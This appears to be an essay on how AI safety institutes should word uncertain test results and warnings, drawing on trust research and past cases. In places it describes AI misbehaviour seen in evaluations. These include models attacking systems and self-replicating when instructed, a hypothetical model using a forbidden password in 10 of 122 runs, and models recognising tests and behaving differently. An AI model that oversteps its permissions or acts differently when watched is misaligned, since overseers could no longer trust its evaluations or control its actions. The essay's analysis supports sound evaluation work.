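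An institute can also inform policy decisions without campaigning for a particular policy. When a model's safeguards fail, the institute can set out what would probably happen if the developer delayed the release, limited access or released the model with closer monitoring. It can write directly to the person who has to decide, as UK AISI did in its November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister.

Who sets the limits of the remit also matters. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether experts are honestly declining a question beyond their competence or ministers have removed the subject to hide an embarrassing finding. An institute could make the difference clearer by publishing its remit, the reasons for any change to it, and a list of the serious problems it has referred elsewhere.

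## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials who leave out experts' doubts, as they did over mad cow disease and L'Aquila, often assume that candour would reduce trust. Psychologists have tested that assumption by randomly assigning people to read a statement with or without its uncertainties. Admitting uncertainty usually does little harm to trust in the people who made the statement, though describing it vaguely does some harm. Admitting uncertainty can also make people less willing to follow the advice.

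### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a health agency announces that a new vaccine prevents 70% of infections. It could admit four quite different things.

- *A numerical range*: the true figure probably lies between 60% and 80%.
- *Weak evidence*: the figure comes from one small trial that lasted three months.
- *Disagreement among experts*: some specialists think the trial overstated the benefit.
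- *A chance of change*: this is the best estimate so far, and the agency may have to revise it.

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants in total, into nearly the same four groups. The results had looked contradictory, but most of the harmful effects came from experiments about disagreement. On average, reading about disagreement never made people trust the source more or accept its message more readily. By the reviewers' count, ranges and probabilities had only good effects or none. Experiments on weak evidence found both good and harmful effects, and few had tested the fourth kind.

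Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement does more damage than a range because people dislike conflict more than vagueness. People may also form something like an average of the experts' opinions, so every dissenter shifts it. And disagreement is the only one of the four that gives readers direct evidence against the claim. A range of 60% to 80% suggests that the agency may be slightly off, whereas a dissenting specialist suggests that it may be wrong. Disagreement also lets readers choose the expert they prefer. In one experiment in the review, reading about a scientific dispute over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more favourable and opponents less so.

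Some of the harm is less serious than it sounds, because in several of the experiments on disagreement, the only clear drop was in readers' sense of how certain the science was. An accurate account of a dispute should have that effect. Ranges have a good record, but the review's table includes an exception, a 1995 study in which a range raised trust but lowered ratings of expertise.

Gustafson and Rice counted how many studies found effects in each direction but did not average the effect sizes. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged effect sizes across 43 articles and found much less difference between disagreement and ranges. Disagreement made attitudes to the message less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations and ranges by 0.15, and neither clearly changed the source's credibility. Admitting gaps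 in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09. All of these effects are tiny. Disagreement probably does some harm, but the evidence that it does more harm than a range is weaker than it looked in 2020.

### Numbers and words

The wording of an admission of uncertainty can matter more than the admission itself. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes a first experiment in which 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment version, one group read only that an official report estimated the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Ratings were on a seven-point scale and averaged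 across all three topics.

| | No uncertainty | Range | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The team ran three more experiments, for a total of 4,249 participants, and pooled the results. Describing the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 and made almost no difference to trust in the source. Words probably did worse because they left readers to guess how large the error might be. A single hedging word did not lower trust, but only because it conveyed no uncertainty. People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was as certain as people who read "116,000" did.

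On 15 October 2019 the researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website. An article about the job market showed each reader, at random, one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short questionnaire, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the readers already thought well of the statisticians and few people have strong feelings about a margin of 0.2 percentage points.

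Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, the study covered 12 countries, and describing uncertainty in vague words lowered trust in both the number and the source.

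A less comfortable explanation for why ranges do so little harm is that many readers may not take in how wide they are. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. In another of their experiments, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, so the true fall could have been almost nothing or nearly twice the headline figure. These people trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no range, although anyone who understood the range should have trusted the figure less.

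An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Slovic, who proposed the asymmetry principle, studied how people react to ranges with Branden Johnson in the 1990s. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in a later analysis that included this work, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

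The broadest recent review found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies, 23 of which had found no effect on their own. The seven studies without major flaws in their method also showed no overall effect.

### Weak evidence and exaggerated doubt

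*The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports two large experiments on public health measures against COVID-19, one of them about eye protection. People who read that the evidence for eye protection was low quality trusted the information less than people who read that the evidence was high quality. They also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. This loss of trust is reasonable, because information based on poor evidence is worth less.

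The evidence conflicts on whether scientists lose trust when they admit the limits of their own work. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news about cancer research. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientist pointed out the study's limitations. But Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) found that people who read a cautious version of an article about vaccines trusted both the scientists and the reporting less, and had less favourable attitudes and intentions towards vaccination, than people who read a confident version. The reaction depended partly on people's beliefs about knowledge and on how much they wanted to hear about scientific uncertainty.

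The effect of admitting uncertainty may also depend on whether people like the conclusion. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence supported what people already believed. For example, a vaccine supporter does not want good news about a vaccine qualified, whereas a sceptic may find the qualification reassuring. The effect did depend on this match. However, van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern for immigration statistics. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to a range in much the same way as everyone else.

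An agency can also express too much doubt. In 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had said there was no link. The new version says that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, although a large body of research has found no link. The psychologist Robert Böhm and his colleagues tested the change in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) by randomly assigning 2,989 American adults to read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less, and the effect was similar whatever their politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

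The experiment doesn't show that uncertainty alone caused the damage, because the new text also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, which could lower trust by itself. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers don't object to openness but think an agency should express doubt in proportion to the evidence. That seems right, and it would also have ruled out the opposite mistake of expressing too little doubt, which British ministers made over BSE.

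### When the advice changes

The practical argument for candour is that an agency that sounds certain may do well only until it turns out to be wrong. Kreps and Kriner (2020) studied this in five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, using changing projections about COVID-19. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, but when the projections changed, that advantage could shrink or even turn into lower trust in science. Emphasising the uncertainty also lowered trust in some situations.

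*When evidence changes*, by a German-led team including Dries and McDowell, tested whether admitting uncertainty early reduces the loss of trust when new data contradict a claim. In this online experiment, 800 people read a statement from an invented health authority that an invented COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Some people read this as a plain fact. Others read that it was uncertain, with either no reason given or one of two explanations: the estimate was imprecise, or the authority had not kept track of every patient. Everyone then learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust among people who had read about the uncertainty beforehand, and explaining the reason for it did no apparent harm.

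This is the best experimental evidence that the US Surgeon General would have lost less trust by admitting doubts about masks in February 2020, but it is not very strong. Charlotte Dries, who led the study, called it "a very artificial setup" in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), and the participants were mostly young, educated and used to the internet. The experiment also tested only cases where the official statement was later reversed. Most are not, and an agency that hedges every statement might lose a little trust each time for protection it seldom needs. Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on how often the agency is wrong, which it may not know when the subject is new.

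### Trust without compliance

People can trust a source for its honesty and still not follow its advice. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. They compared vague statements about a vaccine with statements that disclosed either good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

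That result is bad news for officials who hope to gain compliance by being less candid, because the vague version did not gain it. But a well-written persuasive text may do better than a vague one. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts with balanced ones in two British experiments. The balanced texts set out benefits and harms, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

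The first experiment took place in April 2021 and involved 2,928 adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text, adapted from the health service's website, said only that the vaccines were safe and effective. The balanced text gave trial results, said how often side effects occurred, and said that nobody knew how long protection would last. People found the two about equally trustworthy, at 5.28 and 5.39 out of seven, and were equally willing to get vaccinated. Those who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and it provoked less anger and fewer mental counterarguments. Only the keenest supporters, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy.

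In their second experiment, Kerr and colleagues asked 1,034 people about building a nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced text 0.17 standard deviations more trustworthy than the persuasive one, and its producers 0.20 more trustworthy. But readers of the persuasive text supported the power station more. Kerr and colleagues had not measured support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had increased support or the balanced text had reduced it.

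Whether lower compliance is a problem depends on whether people have good reason for it. Someone who decides not to wear the goggles after learning that the evidence for them is poor has used the information sensibly. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* found a similar reaction in trials in Norway and the United States, where reporting uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in COVID-19 cases. But someone who refuses a vaccine because of a very rare side effect, and then catches a far more dangerous disease, has been honestly informed and is worse off. Dries told Undark that the choice between informing people and getting as many as possible vaccinated is "a question of values".

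Deciding whether to admit uncertainty can be painful for a health agency, since a small drop in vaccination may lead to deaths. An AI safety institute asks much less of the public, so it should lose less by being candid. It may still need a minister or a developer to act on a warning, and either could use an admitted doubt as an excuse for delay. None of these experiments tested ministers or developers.

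### What readers make of "very unlikely"

Numbers help only if readers see them, and many scientific bodies prefer words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, tries to address this by giving its words fixed meanings. It has one scale for confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree, and another for likelihood. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the likelihood scale with those of other bodies.

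| IPCC term | Intended probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports to test how they read terms such as "very likely." In samples from 24 countries, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which weakened both the warning in "very likely" and the reassurance in "very unlikely." Anyone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% overestimates the risk at least threefold. Giving readers the IPCC's conversion table helped somewhat, but printing the numbers next to the words helped more. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* draws on this research.

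Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, got a similar result with 924 people and the scale that American intelligence agencies use. Readers came closest to the intended meaning when the numbers stood in brackets straight after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Using words alone is risky even among professionals, because American intelligence analysts call a 15% chance "very unlikely" while the IPCC uses that phrase only for lower probabilities.

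Experts in the same field can disagree just as widely about what a word means. In a study of Scottish avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, members of the public gave figures for "likely" that ranged from under 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less, and one thought that avalanches were "likely" if eight slopes in 100 would slide. Avalanches are rare on any one slope, so a forecaster may reasonably consider 8% high.

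The Southwood report on BSE used the words "most unlikely", which one reader could have taken to mean one chance in ten and another one in 10,000. A number would have removed that ambiguity, but it would not have made the judgement correct. The IPCC had a careful scale for expressing uncertainty and still published a false claim about Himalayan glaciers.

### One message or several years of them

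Most of these experiments measured trust minutes after people read a single message. Dries and colleagues found in their 2026 review that most studies used fictitious settings without a real communicator. Participants in those studies had no earlier experience of the agency, and no politician was trying to influence their opinion of it.

Timing may matter most when an agency reverses its advice. In the experiment with the invented vaccine, people learned of the change while the original caveat was fresh in their minds. A real agency may change its advice a year later, when hardly anyone remembers the caveat and opponents are sharing a clip that omits it. Ministers dropped Southwood's warning within months. Experiments that show every participant the full text cannot measure how often people leave out a caveat when they repeat advice, or how leaving it out affects trust.

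If an agency repeatedly admits uncertainty, people might learn over several years that its 90% forecasts come true about nine times in ten, and trust it more for that. They might also stop noticing caveats that appear in every announcement. Even the short-term results are hard to compare, because researchers measure different things. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies.

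Surveys about real announcements avoid the artificial setting, but people's stated reasons are a weak guide to causes, just as they were in SteelFisher's survey about health agencies. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said the way scientists and politicians had communicated made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 61% felt key information had been missing, including the uncertainties.

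A better test would randomly vary the wording of an agency's real announcements, as the BBC experiment did with one article, and then survey the same readers for several years, including after the agency got something wrong.

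## How should an AI safety institute word a test result or a warning?

The experiments on admitting uncertainty mostly used figures that readers already partly understood, such as an unemployment rate. An AI test result is harder to word because few people outside the field know what the testers asked the model to do or what its answer implies about ordinary use. An institute has to explain what its test measured as well as how sure it is of the result.

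### What a test can establish

A *capability* test measures what a model can do. A *propensity* test measures what it tends to do without being asked. Neither measures the harm that follows public release, because that harm also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards the developer has added and how well the targets defend themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, discusses a test in which researchers told models to act autonomously, attack deliberately vulnerable systems and try to replicate. Success shows that a model can do these things when told to, but is no evidence that it would try them unprompted, so a headline about an AI "escaping" would be wrong. Mowshowitz rightly points out that some people will give a model exactly those orders, so the capability matters even in a model that wouldn't do this unprompted.

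The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* labels two tests "simplified AI R&D" and "simplified self-replication", so readers know that the real tasks would be harder. The report also compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. A good protocol is one step towards making a pathogen, but someone would still have to get the materials and do the lab work.

One success on a capability test proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompt, supply the right tools or let the model try for long enough. Suppose a model breaks into a certain system in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. Testers who try ten times will see no success about 82% of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. The testers could accurately report that they did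 not get the model to break in during ten attempts, but it would be false to say that the model cannot do it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, describes this as a growing obstacle to evaluating models at all. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. Until those tools exist, an institute can at least avoid claiming more than its current tools can show.

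### The glyphosate dispute

Toxicologists distinguish *hazard*, whether something can cause harm at all, from *risk*, how likely it is to cause harm at the doses people get. Confusion between the two made a public argument over the weedkiller glyphosate much worse.

In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people and proposed an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. To most people it looked as if one of the agencies must have made a mistake.

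IARC judges hazard, so its categories are based on how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, regardless of how much of it people encounter. It therefore puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco, though smoking is far more dangerous. EFSA had to consider doses because it was advising on whether Europeans could safely go on using glyphosate. In May 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency judged that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet. IARC is also part of the WHO, so two WHO expert groups had now published findings that sounded contradictory but were compatible.

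The distinction explains only part of the dispute, though, because EFSA also disagreed with IARC about the hazard. IARC used only publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA assessed the pure substance and included unpublished studies from manufacturers. Nearly 100 scientists signed a letter defending IARC's reading of the evidence. Explaining a dispute like this by saying that the two bodies answered different questions can hide a real disagreement.

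An AI safety institute could easily face a similar dispute. Suppose its testers switch off a model's safeguards and find that it can plan a serious cyber-attack, while the developer reports that hardly any customers have got the released version to do so. Both can be right, because the institute has identified a hazard and the developer has estimated a risk. But if the institute announced only that the model was dangerous, the developer's report would seem to refute it. It would do better to say that the model can plan such an attack without its safeguards, and that the testers did not measure how often people could get past them.

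### Ten runs out of 122

Suppose an institute gives a model some office tasks and forbids it to use a certain password. The model uses the password anyway in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The same model could by chance have used it in 6 runs or in 15, so the testers need the range of underlying rates consistent with the result.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are:

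(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Ten cases in 122 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Suppose the model never uses the password in 122 runs. If its true rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)¹²², which equals 5% when *p* is about 2.4%. Any higher rate would have more than a 95% chance of showing up at least once, so 2.4% is the upper 95% bound. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the model did such tasks a million times a day, a rate of 2.4% would mean 24,000 daily incidents.

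| Result | Poor sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 122 runs | "The AI steals passwords 8.2% of the time." | "In 10 of 122 runs (8%, with a plausible range of 5% to 14%), the model used a password we had told it not to use. We designed the tasks to tempt it, so the rate in ordinary use may be very different." |
| 0 of 122 runs | "The AI does not steal passwords." | "The model did not use the forbidden password in any of 122 runs. A true rate of up to about 2.4% in this test would still fit that result, and other tasks or prompts might bring the behaviour out." |

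The better sentences are longer, so a newspaper will probably shorten them. If an editor cuts the first one to "in 10 of 122 runs", what remains is still true.

A percentage is much less useful without the counts behind it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra found missed safety violations in 19% of transcripts, but does not give the number of transcripts. The 95% confidence interval would be about 13% to 28% if there were 19 such transcripts out of 100, but about 8% to 40% if there were four out of 21.

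The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods. This is reasonable when describing a test would help an attacker, but the institute can normally still publish the number of runs and say that it is withholding the tasks.

### Runs from several models

The simple calculation assumes that every run is an independent draw with the same underlying rate. That assumption fails if the 122 runs came from four different models. Suppose one model produced all ten cases in 31 runs, while the other three produced none in about 30 runs each. The first model's rate is 32%, with an interval of about 19% to 50%. For each of the others, zero cases in 30 runs gives an upper bound of about 9.5%. The pooled rate of 8.2% describes none of the four models, and its interval doesn't reflect the differences between them.

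Repeated runs of one model can also make a result look more precise than it is. If the testers used ten scenarios about 12 times each, a model that fails a scenario once will tend to fail it again, so the later runs add less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is how similar the results within a scenario are. With *ρ* at 0.3, the 122 runs provide only about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 2.5% and 24%. An institute should therefore publish results for each model and each scenario, and give a pooled figure only if it explains what the pool contains.

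### The letter of 29 November 2026

Unlike a test result, a warning about the future doesn't come with counts. The best recent example of such a warning is the letter that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The letter was mainly about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

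According to Self (2026) in *Burnham*, they wrote that companies were "now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Their central conclusion, which they introduced with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way.

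Some of their evidence came from the companies. According to Faisal, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Nobody outside the companies has audited either number. The OpenAI figure measures how much computing the agents used, valued at some price, rather than how much they discovered. The Anthropic figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. The figures suggest that AI is doing far more of the research, but they don't by themselves show how much faster the research is going.

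The institute also has its own measurements. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. This is better evidence because the institute ran the tests, but progress in hacking is only an indirect sign of progress in AI research.

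Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar view of the evidence. They wrote that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research had empirical support, but that it was less clear how much this would speed up gains in capabilities or create severe risks.

De Zoete and Burnikell's letter rightly varies its confidence from one claim to the next. It hedges its forecast but states flatly that there are currently "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. It puts the doubt in the same sentence as the conclusion, so anyone quoting the conclusion would have to cut the doubt deliberately. It also stays well clear of campaigning, unlike Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which eleven days earlier had opened a statement on the same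 subject with the words "Experts agree".

The central sentence is still vague. "Could" fits any probability above zero, and the Prime Minister can't tell from "highly uncertain" whether the directors had in mind a chance of 5% or 50%. It is also unclear what they were uncertain about, since AI might accelerate without oversight failing, or oversight might fail without serious harm. The experiments with ranges suggest that giving a number would have reduced trust in the directors only a little. They might have written, for example (the figures are invented), "we think there is roughly a 20% to 50% chance of this by the end of 2028, and we disagree among ourselves mainly about how fast oversight can improve". The directors could fairly object that nobody has a sound basis for a figure as precise as "34%", but Burnham would still have learned more from a wide range than from "highly uncertain".

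Another weakness of the line about safety techniques is that it could apply to almost any safety measure for future AI, since nobody can have reliable evidence that a technique works on systems that don't exist yet. The directors' argument about late evidence is sound, but someone could use it to justify the same warning every year, whatever happened in between. An institute can avoid that by saying in advance what would make it more or less worried.

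### How the Prime Minister and the press carried it

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham read the letter's central sentence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, including its qualifier. He also told MPs that it was not "all doom". The British ministers who cited Southwood on BSE had been much less careful. The letter was published the same afternoon at Burnham's request, so anyone could check his account against it.

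Downing Street's news story, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was less careful. It mentions that the letter briefed Burnham on "the growing risks" but omits the words "highly uncertain". It quotes him describing a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is more definite than anything in the directors' conclusion. Burnham also talked about the recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Although investigations were still under way, he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. If he was right, the attack is evidence that criminals can misuse AI. It has little bearing on whether AI will soon build itself, but people who heard about both on the same afternoon could think the forecast was partly confirmed.

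The news agencies and political reporters mostly reported the warning accurately. The Straits Times, Self and Faisal gave the qualifier in full, and PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) at least kept "could" in its headline. Other outlets made the message stronger. ABC News' headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the world already at the point that Burnham said it was approaching. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) told Danish readers about an "ominous" letter.

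The most serious change was to report a possibility as an event. The directors had written that the *prospect* of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) reported that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply. Woollacott also dropped a limit from the cyber figures. The AI Security Institute had reported the doubling for "our narrow cyber suite", its own set of tests, but Woollacott wrote about cyber tasks in general. The institute can't stop such changes, but it can put a limit like that in the headline sentence instead of the explanation below it.

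The coverage attributes every policy proposal to Burnham, not to the directors. He wanted a G20 agreement on human control, openness, independent checks and misuse, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI. De Zoete and Burnikell mainly described a danger, and the institute's published remit clearly covers risks from autonomous systems. Their phrase "on the current course" does hint that somebody should change course.

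That separation may not last. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in mid-December. The institute's staff will then be helping design the government's response to a danger they identified. They are probably the best people in government for the job, but critics will find it easier to say that the institute issued the warning to support the policy.

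### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team, by contrast, had to represent more than 100 experts with conflicting opinions. The second full edition of its International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, generally describes confidence in ordinary words and does not use a fixed scale like the IPCC's. It lists gaps in the evidence topic by topic and makes no specific policy recommendations. The first full edition, from January 2025, also marked references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see where the evidence depends on the industry.

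The team reports that experts' views vary widely on the most disputed question, whether people could lose control of AI systems. Some think such scenarios are implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. Reporting this split is more informative than presenting a false consensus, and it shows more about disagreement than the UK AISI letter, in which two directors speak for a whole institute. But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view or what finding would lead them to agree, so they can adopt whichever view they already preferred.

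An AI safety institute could help readers by rating the evidence and the experts' agreement separately, as the IPCC does. Bengio's team might find robust evidence and high agreement that criminals use AI for fraud, but limited evidence and low agreement on loss of control. Readers can work this out from the text of Bengio's report, but a busy minister would get it faster from a label. But labels need long negotiation, and AI evidence goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team published two interim updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

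The team calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

### False alarms and late warnings

Sceptics complained about false alarms well before November. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in the AI industry had been wrong, and that working there made them less reliable. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called the idea of AI destroying humanity a story that the industry itself had imposed. Pitcher (2026) thinks companies spread scare stories because these attract attention and investment (*AI alarmism is all too human*).

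An institute with no product to sell is less open to this charge than a company, but it isn't immune. The Budget had just put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, cyber defences and related work, and a frightening letter can help a case for funding. People who dismiss newer warnings also still bring up GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

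A good adviser will raise some false alarms. Suppose that preparing for a danger costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of harm if the danger is real. Preparation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2%. An adviser who warned every time the chance reached 3% would be right to do so, even though 97 out of 100 warnings would be false alarms. However, this calculation ignores the risk that ministers may stop listening.

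Evidence is mixed on how readily people start to ignore warnings after false alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, which suggests residents had learned to ignore the warnings. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states for a 2019 study, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

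Within an hour or so of a tornado warning, everybody knows whether the tornado came. A warning that AI "could" outrun human control has no deadline, so whoever issues it can't be proved wrong or get credit for being right. A warning that leads people to prevent harm can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 1 January 2000, little went wrong that night, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

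In the best-documented cases, late warnings have done more damage than false alarms. By the time British ministers told the public about the human form of BSE, people had been eating infected beef for years. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right that clear evidence may come only after a sharp acceleration has begun, an institute that waited for proof would risk warning late. It should accept many false alarms for a danger of that size.

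An AI safety institute can limit the harm its warnings do by matching their urgency to the strength of the evidence. Fist and Khan thought some preparation was justified despite substantial uncertainty. Quicker incident reporting, for instance, is a small burden even if nothing happens, so weak evidence is enough to raise it with a minister. Halting development would be very disruptive, so an institute should have much stronger evidence that the danger is close before setting it out as an option.

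Each warning should also carry a probability, a date and the signs to look for. When the date arrives, the institute can publish what happened, even if nothing did. After 10 or 20 such forecasts, ministers could judge the institute by its record, and Ball and Pitcher would have specific claims to dispute.

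## How should an institute disclose and correct its own errors?

An institute that publishes a record of its warnings will sometimes have to publish its mistakes too. The IPCC took nearly three years to withdraw a false claim about Himalayan glaciers, and its chairman at first attacked a paper that contradicted the claim. UK AISI disclosed a serious failure in its testing within a week, but by late November 2026 it had not listed any outside review of the failure.

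### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC rated the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner as "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciologists knew this was physically absurd, because many of the glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. The claim took up a few lines of a 938-page volume and was not in the summary for policymakers.

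The chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation group, which relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting the views of the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. None of this was peer-reviewed research. The chapter's next sentence said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. In a letter to *Science* in January 2010, Graham Cogley and three other scientists traced those areas to a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. Kotlyakov was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and he gave the year as 2350.

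Several reviewers had queried the passage before publication. David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, noticed that, according to the draft, the glaciers would both vanish and cover 100,000 square kilometres in the same year. The Japanese government asked how certain the authors were. Hayley Fowler, a British hydrologist, pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they had been unable to obtain it. Each chapter's review editors were supposed to make sure that authors dealt with such comments, but the claim stayed in the report. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist working on another volume of the report, later said that he had warned colleagues in 2006 and nobody had reacted.

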